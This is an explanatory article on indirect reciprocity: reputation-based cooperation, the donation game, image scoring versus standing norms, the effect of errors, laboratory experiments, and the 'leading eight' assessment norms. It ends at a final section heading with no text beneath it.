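# Indirect reciprocity: reputation norms, gossip and the cost of observing others

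## What indirect reciprocity is and when it can pay

Indirect reciprocity is a form of cooperation in which a person who helps someone else receives help in return from a third party. A helps B; C sees this, or hears about it, and later helps A. C is responding to A's reputation, so indirect reciprocity depends on people keeping track of how others behave and treating them accordingly. Biologists, economists and mathematicians study it as one explanation of why humans cooperate so widely with people who are neither relatives nor regular partners.

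Such cooperation is a puzzle because helpers give something up. If people who help end up with less than people who don't, natural selection should remove the habit of helping. Imitation should remove it too, since people tend to copy those who do well. Kinship explains some helping, because a gene for helping relatives can spread when those relatives often carry the same gene. Repeated dealings between the same two people explain some more. Neither explains why people give to charities that will never give to them, an example from *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006). Nowak compares repeated dealings to barter and indirect reciprocity to money, with reputation as the currency.

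### Direct, indirect and upstream reciprocity

In direct reciprocity, which the biologist Robert Trivers introduced as an idea in 1971, A helps B because B is likely to help A later. Its best-known strategy is tit for tat, which means helping at the first meeting and then copying whatever the partner did last time. This works only if the two are likely enough to meet again. Each needs to remember only their own dealings, whereas indirect reciprocity relies on what *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* calls a group's "collective memories". Sigmund (2015), in *The basis of morality*, repeats a colleague's remark that direct reciprocity needs a face and indirect reciprocity needs a name.

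In "upstream" reciprocity, people help because they themselves received help. If A helps B, B then helps C, as when someone holds a door for us and we hold it for the next person. Reputation plays no part. Dubey and Chakraborty (2026), in *Upstream reciprocity versus downstream reciprocity*, analyze the simplest case, a large population of upstream reciprocators and people who never help. At any moment, a fraction h of the reciprocators feel grateful enough to help whomever they meet, so both types receive the same amount of help on average. But only the reciprocators bear the cost of helping, so their average payoff is always lower by h times that cost, however large the benefit is, and the people who never help take over. Upstream reciprocators can survive if the model also includes people who go by reputation, because those people withhold help from known defectors. Researchers call the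 reputation-based kind "downstream" reciprocity when they need to distinguish the two, but "indirect reciprocity" on its own usually means this kind.

The name comes from the biologist Richard Alexander, who built on a suggestion by Trivers that the return for a good deed might come from someone other than the beneficiary. In *The Biology of Moral Systems* (1987), Alexander claimed that moral systems are systems of indirect reciprocity. According to Sigmund, Alexander had two routes in mind. One is a loop in which A helps B, B helps C and C helps A. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson modelled such loops in 1989 and found them fragile, because such a roundabout return easily breaks off. In the other, an observer sees A help B and therefore picks A as a partner. Economists had arrived at similar ideas. *Stern-Judging* (Pacheco, Santos and Chalub, 2006) credits Robert Sugden and Michihiro Kandori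 with earlier work on indirect reciprocity as a way for a community to enforce good conduct. In Sugden's 1986 model, one randomly chosen player needs help in each round, the others can contribute, and players keep their good standing by helping others in good standing.

Nowak and Sigmund's 1998 model, in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, set off most of the later research. Alexander had thought of indirect reciprocity as growing out of direct reciprocity when there is an audience. Nowak and Sigmund removed direct reciprocity by assuming that the same two players practically never meet twice, and showed that cooperation could still hold. People do seem to respond to an audience. Sigmund reports that in economic experiments, the propensity to help frequently more than doubles when players know that others will learn of their decision.

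### The donation game

Nearly all the theory uses a simple game called the donation game. Two players are drawn at random from a large population, one as the donor and the other as the recipient. The donor can give the recipient a benefit b at a cost c to itself, where b is larger than c. If the donor refuses, neither player gains or loses anything. If the game is played only once, the donor's best move is to refuse and avoid the cost. Yet if everybody refuses, nobody earns anything, while if everybody helps, each player earns b − c for every two turns, one as donor and one as recipient.

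Suppose that every player has a reputation, either good or bad. Three strategies matter most:

- An unconditional cooperator always helps.
- An unconditional defector never does.
- A discriminator helps recipients of good reputation and refuses those of bad reputation.

*Picking strategies in games of cooperation* also lists a fourth logical possibility, the "antidiscriminator", who helps only the bad. Each of these strategies is an action rule, which donors use to decide whether to help. Observers use a separate assessment rule to judge a donor good or bad after an action. Together the two rules make up a social norm.

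Donors and observers can both make errors. In an implementation error, a donor means to help but fails, perhaps through lack of money or forgetfulness, and observers who see only the outcome will count it as a refusal. In an assessment error, the donor does help, but an observer judges the act differently from what the assessment rule prescribes, so a good player now has a bad reputation with at least one person.

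Payoffs in the game stand for reproductive success, or for how often others imitate a player. A strategy spreads when its users earn more than the average. It is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone uses it, rare users of any other strategy cannot displace it. Unconditional defection is stable in this sense because a lone discriminator among defectors may lose c by helping strangers but never meets anyone who will help in return. Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak (2015) examined 256 possible social norms in *Reputation Effects in Public and Private Interactions* and found defection stable under every one. A theory of indirect reciprocity therefore has to show that there is also a stable state in which people help, and how a population might reach it.

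### Deriving the condition

The simplest derivation is in the supporting text to Nowak's 2006 article. Discriminators know the reputation of any given player with probability q. When they don't know it, they give the recipient the benefit of the doubt and help. To keep the sums short, let both members of a pair act once as donor and once as recipient. (Assigning only one role to each would halve every payoff and change nothing.)

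Take a population made up almost entirely of discriminators.

1. A discriminator meets another discriminator. Each helps the other, so each pays c and receives b. The payoff is b − c.
2. A defector meets a discriminator. With probability q the discriminator knows what the defector is and refuses. With probability 1 − q the discriminator does not know, and helps. The defector pays nothing, so the expected payoff is (1 − q)b.
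3. Defectors cannot spread if b − c is larger than (1 − q)b. Subtracting b from both sides and changing signs leaves qb > c, or q > c/b.

A defector saves c by never helping, but the resulting reputation means losing a benefit b with probability q. Cooperation holds when this expected loss, qb, exceeds c.

With b = 5 and c = 1, a discriminator earns 4 and a defector earns 5(1 − q). These payoffs are equal at q = 0.2, so defectors earn less than discriminators if people know the reputations of more than one in five of those they meet.

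This shows only whether an established habit of helping can resist defectors. To see how the habit gets started, let a share x of the population be discriminators and the rest defectors. A discriminator earns b − c from other discriminators but loses c to each defector who goes unrecognised, for a total of x(b − c) − (1 − x)(1 − q)c. A defector earns x(1 − q)b. Discriminators do better when x is larger than (1 − q)c / [q(b − c)]. The table gives the results for b = 5 and c = 1, with payoffs for a population made up almost entirely of discriminators.

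| Chance q of knowing a reputation | Discriminator earns | Defector earns | Share of discriminators needed to spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 4.5 | no share is enough |
| 0.2 | 4 | 4 | no share is enough |
| 0.3 | 4 | 3.5 | above 58% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2.5 | above 25% |
| 0.9 | 4 | 0.5 | above 3% |

So at q = 0.3 cooperation is safe once it exists but would have great trouble arising among defectors. Nowak gives two stricter conditions that account for this difficulty. Discriminators win from more than half of all possible starting mixtures only if b/c exceeds (2 − q)/q, which in the example requires q above one third. When selection is weak, a single discriminator in a finite population of defectors has a better-than-chance probability of taking over only if b/c exceeds (3 − 2q)/q, which here requires q above three sevenths, or about 0.43.

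The condition q > c/b has the same form as two other well-known rules. Hamilton's rule for help among kin is r > c/b, where r is the genetic relatedness of donor and recipient. The condition for direct reciprocity is w > c/b, where w is the chance that the same two players meet again. Nowak's payoffs for direct and indirect reciprocity are also the same, up to a constant factor, when q replaces w.

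### How much people have to know

The short derivation starts with reputations already in place, whereas players in Nowak and Sigmund's fuller version have to earn them. Everyone begins with a good reputation, and a defector benefits from it until first refusing to help. Players must therefore live long enough for defectors to lose help because of their bad reputations. The condition q > c/b still applies, but the average number of rounds per lifetime must also exceed (bq + c)/(bq − c), where a player acts in each round as either donor or recipient. For b = 5 and c = 1, the threshold for q is 0.2, and the minimum number of rounds is about 2.3 when q = 0.5 and 9 when q = 0.25.

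Nowak and Sigmund found that once discriminators make up more than c/b of the population, those who are more willing to trust strangers do better than those who are less willing. Helping an unknown recipient costs the donor c, but it also earns the donor a good reputation, which is worth b whenever the next donor is a discriminator.

Group size matters because it affects q. In one of their computer simulations, about ten randomly chosen players witnessed each act whatever the size of the group, so the share of players who saw it fell from about half in groups of 20 to about a tenth in groups of 100. Cooperative strategies made up 90% of the population on average in groups of 20, 47% in groups of 50 and 18% in groups of 100, even though the number of interactions per player stayed the same.

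Why people are ignorant also matters. In the derivation above, someone's record exists but the donor doesn't know it. Ohtsuki and colleagues studied a different case, in which nobody sees the act and so the donor's reputation doesn't change. In their model, a fraction p of interactions are public, and others find out about a private one with probability q. A player who refuses to help in private saves c, but if others find out, the player gets no help until somebody sees them do a good deed. Overall, an act becomes known with probability p + (1 − p)q, so the player waits 1/[p + (1 − p)q] rounds on average and loses b in each. Honest helping survives if q times that total loss is greater than c.

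This condition is easier to meet than q > c/b. If half of all interactions are public, with b = 5 and c = 1, the condition is met when slightly more than one in nine private acts becomes known. If all interactions are private, q cancels out and any b larger than c is enough, because cheats are seldom caught but, once caught, are also seldom seen making amends. The result assumes that players keep interacting for a very long time, so that a bad reputation has time to harm them.

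### What the condition takes for granted

The inequality q > c/b protects a population only against defectors. When there are no defectors, unconditional cooperators earn exactly as much as discriminators, so their numbers can drift upwards by chance. If discriminators fall to a share x and everyone else cooperates unconditionally, a newly arrived defector earns b(1 − xq), while the others earn b − c. The defector can therefore spread if x is below c/(bq). With b = 5, c = 1 and q = 0.5, that happens once fewer than 40% of the population discriminate. Nowak and Sigmund's simulations showed endless cycles in which unconditional cooperators replaced discriminators, defectors replaced unconditional cooperators, and discriminators then replaced defectors. Frequent attempts by defectors to invade can make cooperation safer, since each failed attempt reduces the number of unconditional cooperators.

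The derivation also assumes that reputations are accurate. A modest rate of independent mistakes would do little harm by itself. If discriminators misread one known reputation in ten, in either direction, they help each other a little less often and defectors a little more often, which raises the threshold in the example from 0.20 to about 0.24. This calculation assumes that each mistake causes only one missed or misplaced act of help and doesn't affect anyone's later opinions. It also assumes that all players share the same opinion of each person. When players hold separate opinions, a single mistake can lead to further disagreements.

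The model also assumes that discriminators have the information represented by q without having to gather it, although watching others or asking about them takes time and effort that an unconditional cooperator would save.

The last assumption is easy to miss because it enters through step 1, where discriminators always help one another, even those who have refused a defector. Reputation in this derivation reveals a player's type, so refusing a defector doesn't damage the refuser's reputation. Real observers, however, see only what a player does. Under image scoring, the simplest assessment rule, any refusal gives the donor a bad reputation, so a discriminator who refuses a known defector risks losing the help of every other discriminator who knows of it.

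## Image scoring and standing

Nowak and Sigmund acknowledged this difficulty when they introduced image scoring in 1998. Cooperation still won in their computer simulations, but the simulated players had short lives and never failed to give help they meant to give. When other researchers allowed for such failures, image scoring no longer sustained cooperation, and another assessment rule, standing, did better.

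### How image scoring works

In the original version, a reputation is a whole number called an image score. Every player starts at 0. Donors gain a point when they help and lose one when they refuse, whoever the recipient is. The recipient's score stays the same. Each player's strategy is also a number, k, and the player helps any recipient whose score is at least k. Scores range from −5 to +5 and k from −5 to +6, so a player with k = −5 always helps and a player with k = +6 never does. A player with k = 0 helps anyone whose score is zero or higher, including newcomers.

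Nowak and Sigmund started with 100 players using a random mix of strategies. In each generation they drew 125 random pairs, which gave each player an average of 2.5 interactions as donor or recipient. Helping lowered the donor's payoff by 0.1 and raised the recipient's by 1. Players then had offspring in proportion to their payoffs, and the offspring inherited the strategy but not the score. After 150 generations almost everyone used k = 0, the strictest strategy that still helps newcomers, and after 166 generations everyone did.

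Nowak and Sigmund also ran a version for ten million generations, with 300 pairs per generation, in which one offspring in a thousand took up a random new strategy. The population went through the cycles described earlier, but cooperation lasted much longer when they left out unconditional cooperators.

These conditions favored discriminators, because a recipient gained ten times what the donor gave up, and players who refused to help seldom had enough later interactions to suffer for it. Nowak and Sigmund point out that if a player has only two interactions in a lifetime, the chance of being a donor first and a recipient afterwards is one in four, so most defectors never face punishment, and neither do most discriminators who have refused a defector.

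Nowak and Sigmund reduced the score to two values for their mathematical analysis. A player is good if they helped the last time they were a donor, and bad if they refused. Most later work uses this version, which also makes the problem with image scoring easiest to see.

### What errors do to image scoring

Milinski (2016), in *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions*, describes the early theoretical challenge to image scoring. In 2001 Leimar and Hammerstein questioned its suitability. They found that Sugden's (1986) standing rule was better at establishing cooperation in a model with a more complex population structure. In *A tale of two defectors* (2003), Panchanathan and Boyd showed that image scoring cannot support indirect reciprocity once players make errors.

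To see why, suppose that everyone is a discriminator and knows everyone else's score. In each round every player acts once as donor and once as recipient, and intended help fails with probability e. Let g be the share of players who are good.

1. A donor meets a good recipient with probability g and tries to help. The attempt succeeds with probability 1 − e, and the donor is then good.
2. A donor who meets a bad recipient refuses, and is then bad.
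3. The share of good players in the next round is therefore g' = (1 − e)g.

In a population with no defectors, where everyone starts out good and one in twenty attempts to help fails, the share of good players falls to 77% after five rounds, 60% after ten, 36% after twenty and 8% after fifty. Each bad recipient makes one donor bad in every round, so the number of bad players never falls, and every new error adds to it.

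The share of good players declines more slowly when donors know less about recipients' scores, so image scoring does worst when everybody is fully informed, which is odd for a reputation system. Suppose donors know a recipient's score only with probability q and help when they don't know it. The equation then becomes g' = (1 − e)(1 − q + qg), which follows from the payoff equations in *Indirect Reciprocity, Image-Scoring and Moral Hazard* (Brandt and Sigmund, 2005). With e = 0.05, the share of good players settles at about 66% when q = 0.9 and at about 90% when q = 0.5.

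Even with a healthy share of good players, discriminators have a second problem. Brandt and Sigmund compared how much discriminators and unconditional cooperators earn beyond what defectors earn, and found a simple relation:

discriminator's advantage = (1 − q + qg) × unconditional cooperator's advantage

The bracket is the fraction of recipients whom a discriminator tries to help. Under image scoring, helping a bad recipient improves a donor's reputation exactly as much as helping a good one. If helping increases a donor's earnings, it therefore does so every time, and unconditional cooperators earn the most. If it doesn't, defectors earn the most. Discriminators always earn an amount between the other two.

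Which case applies depends on the share of discriminators in the population, since only they reward a good score. Helping brings a net benefit when that share is above c/[bq(1 − e)], which is 42% for b = 5, c = 1, q = 0.5 and e = 0.05. Above this level, unconditional cooperators gain ground until the share of discriminators has fallen to 42%, where all three strategies do equally well and any further fall lets defectors take over. Selection favours unconditional cooperators over discriminators because of errors, without which they could replace discriminators only by chance.

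Researchers briefly disagreed about how bad this is for image scoring. Fishman found that a mixture of discriminators and unconditional cooperators could keep defectors out if every player lived for the same number of rounds, whereas Panchanathan and Boyd had assumed a constant chance of another round. Brandt and Sigmund thought both assumptions unrealistic, because people join a population at different times. In their model, which includes these staggered entries, defectors win whatever the distribution of lifetimes. The result also holds if some strategies are more error-prone than others, or if discriminators refuse to help strangers instead of trusting them.

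### Standing and justified defection

Under Sugden's rule, everybody starts in good standing and loses it by failing to help someone in good standing. Refusing to help someone in bad standing is a justified defection and does not damage the refuser's standing. In a population of discriminators, simple standing differs from image scoring only in how it treats justified defections.

This greatly raises the share of good players, g. A donor who meets a good recipient is good afterwards with probability 1 − e, as before, but a donor who meets a bad recipient and refuses is now good as well. The share in the next round is therefore g' = g(1 − e) + (1 − g) = 1 − eg, and g settles at 1/(1 + e). With e = 0.05, that is about 95%, which the population reaches after one round and then maintains. People still become bad through errors, but not by refusing someone who is bad. Even if everyone started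 out bad, they would all justifiably refuse each other once and be good in the next round.

Justified defection also changes who earns the most. The table extends Brandt and Sigmund's payoff calculation to simple standing, with b = 5, c = 1, q = 0.5 and e = 0.05. The calculation assumes that nearly everyone is a discriminator and that observers know a recipient's standing whenever they judge a donor.

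| Strategy | Payoff per round, image scoring | Payoff per round, simple standing |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminator | 3.62 | 3.71 |
| Unconditional cooperator | 3.68 | 3.69 |
| Unconditional defector | 2.38 | 2.49 |

Under simple standing, discriminators and unconditional cooperators have equally good reputations, but discriminators get a higher payoff because they don't help bad recipients. The difference is small (about 0.02 per round) because there are few bad recipients to refuse. Under image scoring, unconditional cooperators get the higher payoff.

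Panchanathan and Boyd found that cooperation based on standing is evolutionarily stable. According to *Indirect Reciprocity under Incomplete Observation*, which compares the earlier models, this was true of two action rules, the discriminator's and a variant called contrite tit for tat. Players using this variant who lose their good standing by accident make up for it by helping the next recipient, whoever that is.

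Standing requires more information than image scoring. Suppose C sees A refuse B. For image scoring, C needs only first-order information, which is what A did. For standing, C also needs second-order information, which is whether B was good or bad when A refused. C may struggle to work this out from a record of past actions alone. B may have refused somebody too, and whether that refusal was justified depends on the standing of B's recipient, which depends on an earlier decision, and so on. Milinski argues that a single missing interaction can leave C unable to judge.

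C can avoid all this by keeping an up-to-date opinion of B. But then C must have followed B's conduct, and A's refusal will look unjustified if A and C disagree about B. C could also ask others about B. Brandt and Sigmund think rumour would make the task easier but also make misperception and manipulation more likely, and they allow that people may be unable to keep track of standing at all.

### Defences of image scoring

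Milinski defends image scoring as a way to handle these difficulties. If someone's score is the sum of everything they have done, a few gaps in the record hardly matter. A person with a score of +15 is clearly helpful, even if an observer missed some of their decisions or can't tell whether a particular refusal was justified.

This defence relies on the original whole-number score, which is also much more robust to errors. Suppose everyone uses k = 0, everyone knows every score, 5% of intended help fails and each player acts as donor once per round. The share of players with a score of 0 or above is then 95% after one round and stays above 99% from the fourth round on. Most players soon have a few points in reserve, so they still receive help after failing once or refusing one defector. The collapse to 36% after twenty rounds comes from judging people only on their latest decision.

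Tolerance also has a weakness, because a player with a score of +5 can refuse five people in a row and still get help from everyone who uses k = 0. A version of this problem appeared in Nowak and Sigmund's simulations when players could choose to help only if the recipient's score was high enough and their own was below some level h. When everyone knew all scores, the most common strategy was to help recipients at 0 or above, but only while one's own score was below 1. Nobody demanded a higher score, so players gained nothing by earning one. Donors helped in 55% of interactions. When only some of the players saw each act, the most common strategy had h = 4, since a donor needed to do more good deeds to be sure that people knew of some, and donors helped in 57% of interactions.

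Brandt and Sigmund proposed a different solution, adapted from a model by Mohtashemi and Mui in which people who receive help also gain the helper's acquaintances. Brandt and Sigmund assumed only that players know more people's scores as they get older. A discriminator then recognises and refuses more bad recipients each round than in the one before. Each refusal saves c immediately, but the help a player loses in a round depends on the smaller number of refusals in the previous round, so the savings stay larger than the losses.

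As a result, discriminators and unconditional cooperators can settle into a stable mixture that defectors cannot invade. If q averages 0.5 over a lifetime and 0.4 for the round before, with b = 5, c = 1 and e = 0.05, discriminators make up about 53% of the mixture. Leaving aside each player's first round, defectors could invade only if that share fell below 42%. Such a mixture requires players to be well informed on average and likely to live for more than one round. It can also arise if players know fewer others as they age, provided that discriminators refuse to help strangers. Brandt and Sigmund note that in both cases people should become less generous as they get older.

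Other proposals change what donors can do. In the standard model, donors meet recipients at random, and a discriminator who meets a defector has to refuse to help. Roberts (2015), in *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, let donors give to anyone in their group or to nobody, so they could pass over a defector and help someone else. Under image scoring, random pairing produced the familiar cycles, while partner choice led to almost complete cooperation.

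Tanaka, Ohtsuki and Ohtsubo (2016), in *The price of being seen to be just*, kept the random pairing but let donors who refuse to help throw away the amount c that they saved. Observers regard donors who do this as good, and those who refuse and keep the money as bad. Observers need only first-order information, and a selfish player gains nothing by faking the signal because it costs as much as helping. With occasional errors, the strategy resists both defectors and unconditional cooperators if the chance of another round is above 2c/(b + c), or one third for b = 5 and c = 1. The solution is wasteful, however, because the discarded money benefits nobody.

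### Which rule people follow

*Cooperation through image scoring in humans* (Wedekind and Milinski, 2000) reports the first laboratory test. Swiss students played the donation game in eight groups of ten. Each student played under a pseudonym and acted six times as donor and six times as recipient. Giving cost the donor 2 Swiss francs and earned the recipient 4. Donors could see all the recipient's earlier choices and knew that the recipient could not repay them directly. In seven of the eight groups, recipients who got money had a higher average image score than those who got nothing.

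According to *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* (Tateishi and Imada, 2026), later experiments by Seinen and Schram (2006) and by Engelmann and Fischbacher (2009) also found that people use first-order information. But people who follow standing would use it too, and someone who helps often will usually have both a high score and a good standing. To tell the two rules apart, an experimenter has to look at how people treat those who refused to help a defector.

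Milinski and colleagues tested in 2001 whether people follow image scoring or standing. They formed 23 groups of six participants and added to each a seventh player, secretly instructed never to help. Anyone who then refused to help this "NO-player" had a good justification. If the others followed standing, they would keep helping that person as usual, while if they followed image scoring, they would help less. Over 16 rounds, participants who had refused the NO-player were refused almost as often as image scoring predicts, and much more often than standing predicts.

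The experimenters displayed both first-order and second-order information to 12 of the groups, and only first-order information to the other 11. This made no obvious difference. Milinski attributes this to participants having watched every interaction anyway, so we can't learn much from the comparison about people who lack second-order information. Tateishi and Imada add that participants had to remember a lot while making their own decisions, so they may have ignored second-order information because they couldn't keep track of it, even if they thought it relevant.

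The participants seem to have expected others to use image scoring. Those who refused the NO-player then refused other people less often, which they would not have needed to do if their groupmates accepted the refusal as justified. Tanaka and colleagues found a similar concern among Japanese students who played 100 rounds against a computer program they believed was other people. Students in one condition could throw away the money they had kept by refusing, and 48 of 52 did so at least once. The 19 who gave to good recipients but usually refused bad ones used this option 34% of the time, compared with less than 1% for the 13 who usually refused even good recipients.

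Concern for reputation also makes these games hard to interpret, because a donor who helps a low scorer may simply want a better score. Semmann and colleagues measured the strength of this motive in an experiment that Milinski describes. Each player used two pseudonyms in a game about contributing to a common fund, and only one of them carried over into a later helping game. Players contributed much more under the name that carried over.

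In a 2009 experiment by Ule and colleagues, donors saw the recipient's past behaviour and could buy second-order information for a small sum. They could then help, do nothing or pay to harm the recipient. Tateishi and Imada report that conditional helpers who relied on first-order information alone were about twice as common as those who used both kinds. Swakman and colleagues (2016) also charged for second-order information, and their participants used it only to judge people who had refused to help. They were more likely to help someone who had refused a bad recipient than someone who had refused a good one.

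Reviewers disagree about how to interpret the results of Bolton and colleagues. Milinski describes them as similar to those of the NO-player experiment. Tateishi and Imada count them as evidence that donors use second-order information, since donors helped most when they had it and favoured people who had refused a bad recipient over those who had refused a good one.

Asking people to rate a donor avoids the problem of self-interest, because the raters have no reputation at stake. In a 2020 vignette study by Yamamoto and colleagues, participants approved of helping whether the recipient was good or bad. They disapproved of refusing to help a good recipient and were neutral about refusing a bad one.

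Tateishi and Imada built on these vignettes with 604 Japanese participants. They tested whether people pay more attention to second-order information within their own group, using two artificial groups based on whether participants preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. Each participant rated 16 donors from 0 (bad) to 100 (good). The donors had either given or refused money to a recipient who had given in all or none of the last five rounds.

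Participants rated donors who refused a good recipient about 16 points lower than donors who refused a bad one. They rated donors who helped a good recipient only about 4 points higher than donors who helped a bad one. Participants generally rated donors more favourably when donor and recipient both belonged to the participant's own group. For donors who helped, the recipient's reputation affected ratings by about 6 points more when both belonged to the participant's group than when both belonged to the other group. For donors who refused, there was no clear difference between groups in the effect of the recipient's reputation, so people seem to use this second-order information about outsiders as well.

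Tateishi and Imada also asked participants whether they would donate to each donor themselves, and the answers conflict with the ratings. Participants were more willing to give to someone who had refused a good recipient than to someone who had refused a bad one, whereas image scoring predicts no difference and standing predicts the opposite. Tateishi and Imada wonder whether people dislike those who seem too generous, but say they have no clear explanation. The question was exploratory and no real donation depended on it, so the result needs repeating with money at stake. It does show that ratings are an unreliable guide to whom people would help.

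In 2018, Okada and colleagues observed actual helping decisions. Research Outreach's *Social dilemmas reveal selective inattention in indirect reciprocity* describes how 152 university students played more than 50 rounds of an online helping game. Before each decision, they could look up what the recipient had done in the previous five rounds (first-order information) and how the recipient's own recipients had behaved, in any order. Most earlier experimenters had presented first-order information first. Whether the recipient had helped or refused mattered a great deal if the recipient had been dealing with good players, but made no significant difference if they had been dealing with bad ones. Some students who first learned that the recipient had been dealing with bad players didn't look up the rest.

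Tateishi and Imada add that students in the same experiment helped people who had helped others, regardless of who those others were. Together, the two findings imply that people lost help mainly by refusing someone good, as we would expect under simple standing. This is hard to reconcile with the NO-player experiment. The results may differ because Okada's students could look up the information they wanted, while the participants in 2001 had to follow and remember a whole group's decisions.

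Okada prefers a slightly different interpretation, based on a rule called Staying that Sasaki, Okada and Nakai had proposed a year earlier in *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity* (2017). Under Staying, observers do not judge how a donor treats a bad recipient, so the donor's reputation stays the same. The rule fits the students' lack of interest in how people treat bad recipients, and perhaps also the neutral ratings for refusing them. It protects discriminators almost as well as simple standing does. In a population of discriminators who know every reputation, the share of good players settles at 1 − e, or 95% when one attempt in twenty fails. The exception is a population in which everybody is bad, because nobody could become good again.

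## The leading eight norms

Image scoring, simple standing and Staying are three of the many rules by which observers could judge a donor. In *How should we define goodness?* (2004), the biologists Ohtsuki and Iwasa examined every rule of a certain kind and found eight that can sustain cooperation.

### The search

An assessment rule of this kind can use the donor's reputation, the recipient's reputation and what the donor did. Each of these has two possible values, which makes eight situations. A rule labels the donor good or bad in each one, so there are 2^8 = 256 assessment rules. Donors know both reputations before they act, so an action rule covers four situations, which gives 2^4 = 16 action rules. Ohtsuki and Iwasa examined all 256 × 16 = 4,096 combinations.

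Ohtsuki and Iwasa assumed that assessment is public, that donors sometimes fail to give the help they intend, and that observers sometimes report the wrong reputation to the public. In their original model, which they developed further in *The leading eight* (2006), both members of a pair decide at the same time whether to help. Later authors mostly use one donor and one recipient, as in the calculations below.

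Murase and Hilbe (2023), in *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic and dual reputation updates*, set out two tests a norm must pass. First, if everyone follows the norm, the share of donors who help must approach 100% as errors become rarer. Second, when errors are rare but still happen, anyone who switches to one of the other 15 action rules must earn less than everyone else. The second test needs errors because without them everyone would stay good, and how people treat the bad would not matter.

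### Five fixed assessments and three free ones

All eight successful norms agree on five of the eight situations.

| Donor was | Recipient was | Donor | Donor becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | good | helps | good |
| good | good | refuses | bad |
| bad | good | helps | good |
| bad | good | refuses | bad |
| good | bad | refuses | good |
| good | bad | helps | either |
| bad | bad | helps | either |
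| bad | bad | refuses | either |

Murase and Hilbe's derivation shows why. Suppose that a norm works, so that nearly everyone is good, and that bad donors are expected to help good recipients.

1. Good donors must help good recipients and stay good by doing so, since this is what happens in almost every interaction.
2. Good donors must refuse bad recipients, or a bad reputation would cost nothing.
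3. Refusing a good recipient must make a good donor bad. Otherwise donors could save c without a penalty.
4. Refusing a good recipient must also leave a bad donor bad, while helping one must make the donor good. Otherwise bad donors would have no reason to help.
5. A good donor who refuses a bad recipient must stay good. Players are equally likely to be donor or recipient in each round, so a bad player has on average one turn as recipient before the next turn as donor. If that turn made the refuser bad, each bad player would create another before recovering, and bad reputations would never die out.

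The other three situations matter much less because good donors don't intend to help bad recipients and two bad players seldom meet. The donor's action in each of these situations can be judged good or bad, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 norms. The table uses the numbering and names from Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*.

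| Norm | Good donor helps bad recipient | Bad donor helps bad recipient | Bad donor refuses bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, standing | good | good | bad |
| L2, consistent standing | bad | good | bad |
| L3, simple standing | good | good | good |
| L4 | good | bad | good |
| L5 | bad | good | good |
| L6, stern judging | bad | bad | good |
| L7, Staying | good | bad | bad |
| L8, judging | bad | bad | bad |

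Six of the norms use the discriminator's action rule. The other two, L1 and L2, use contrite tit for tat, in which bad donors help everybody, because under these norms a bad donor can regain a good reputation by helping a bad recipient but not by refusing one.

Simple standing and stern judging are the only two of the leading eight norms that ignore the donor's own reputation. They must therefore give good and bad donors the same label for the same act. Since a good donor who refuses to help a bad recipient stays good, a bad donor who does so must become good. The only remaining choice is whether helping a bad recipient is good (simple standing) or bad (stern judging).

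Image scoring is not on the list because it makes a good donor bad for refusing a bad recipient, and so fails both tests.

Ohtsuki and Iwasa, in *Global analyses of evolutionary dynamics and exhaustive search for social norms* (2007), studied the 16 assessment rules that ignore the donor's reputation, in populations of discriminators, unconditional cooperators and defectors. Discriminators were evolutionarily stable under three of them: simple standing, stern judging (which the paper calls Kandori) and shunning. Under shunning, a donor earns a good reputation only by helping a good recipient, so a donor who meets a bad recipient becomes bad whatever they do. This rule gives donors the right incentives, but bad reputations spread as they do under image scoring, so shunning is not one of the leading eight.

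Murase and Hilbe also found sixteen norms that pass both tests only when b is more than twice c. Under these norms, bad donors refuse even good recipients and become good again anyway. A player who refuses a good recipient therefore saves c twice, once with the original refusal and once while bad, but loses b once on average. According to *Social norms in indirect reciprocity with ternary reputations*, the leading eight are the only norms that keep cooperation stable over a broad range of benefit-to-cost ratios.

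### What happens after one mistake

Suppose that everyone is good, and that A means to help B but fails.

1. Everyone learns that A refused a good recipient, so A becomes bad.
2. C meets A as a recipient and refuses. C stays good, because A was bad.
3. A meets D, who is good, and helps. A becomes good, and so everyone is good again.

These steps are the same under simple standing and stern judging. A meets an average of one donor before step 3, so a mistaken refusal leads on average to one further refusal, and A loses one benefit b. The same holds for a deliberate refusal, which saves A c but loses A b, so without errors refusing leaves A worse off whenever b is larger than c.

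Errors weaken this incentive, because good deeds sometimes go unrewarded and bad ones unpunished. Glynatsi and colleagues calculated the exact condition for simple standing and stern judging:

b/c > 1 / [(1 − 2μ)(1 − e)(1 − d)]

Here μ is the chance that the public assigns the opposite of the correct reputation, e is the chance that intended help fails, and d is the chance that observers mistake a refusal for help. If each is one in ten, b must be more than about 1.54 times c. Of the eight norms, Staying tolerates the widest range of error rates. Under Staying, a bad player can regain a good reputation only by helping a good recipient, so a bad reputation lasts longer and a player who refuses to help loses more.

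Simple standing and stern judging have the same threshold, but Glynatsi and colleagues found that players who deviate from the prescribed action rule lose more on average under stern judging. Unconditional cooperators show why. The table gives average payoffs for one turn as donor plus one as recipient, when nearly everyone is a discriminator, everyone knows all reputations, b = 5, c = 1 and one in twenty attempts to help fails.

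| Strategy | Simple standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminator | 3.62 | 3.62 |
| Unconditional cooperator | 3.57 | 3.36 |
| Unconditional defector | 0.23 | 0.23 |

Discriminators never help bad recipients, so their payoff is the same under simple standing and stern judging. Unconditional cooperators do help bad recipients, which loses them c under either norm and also gives them a bad reputation under stern judging. The discriminators' lead over them is therefore nearly six times as large under stern judging as under simple standing, which makes it harder for unconditional cooperators to become common by chance and allow defectors to spread.

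### Is stern judging the best of the eight?

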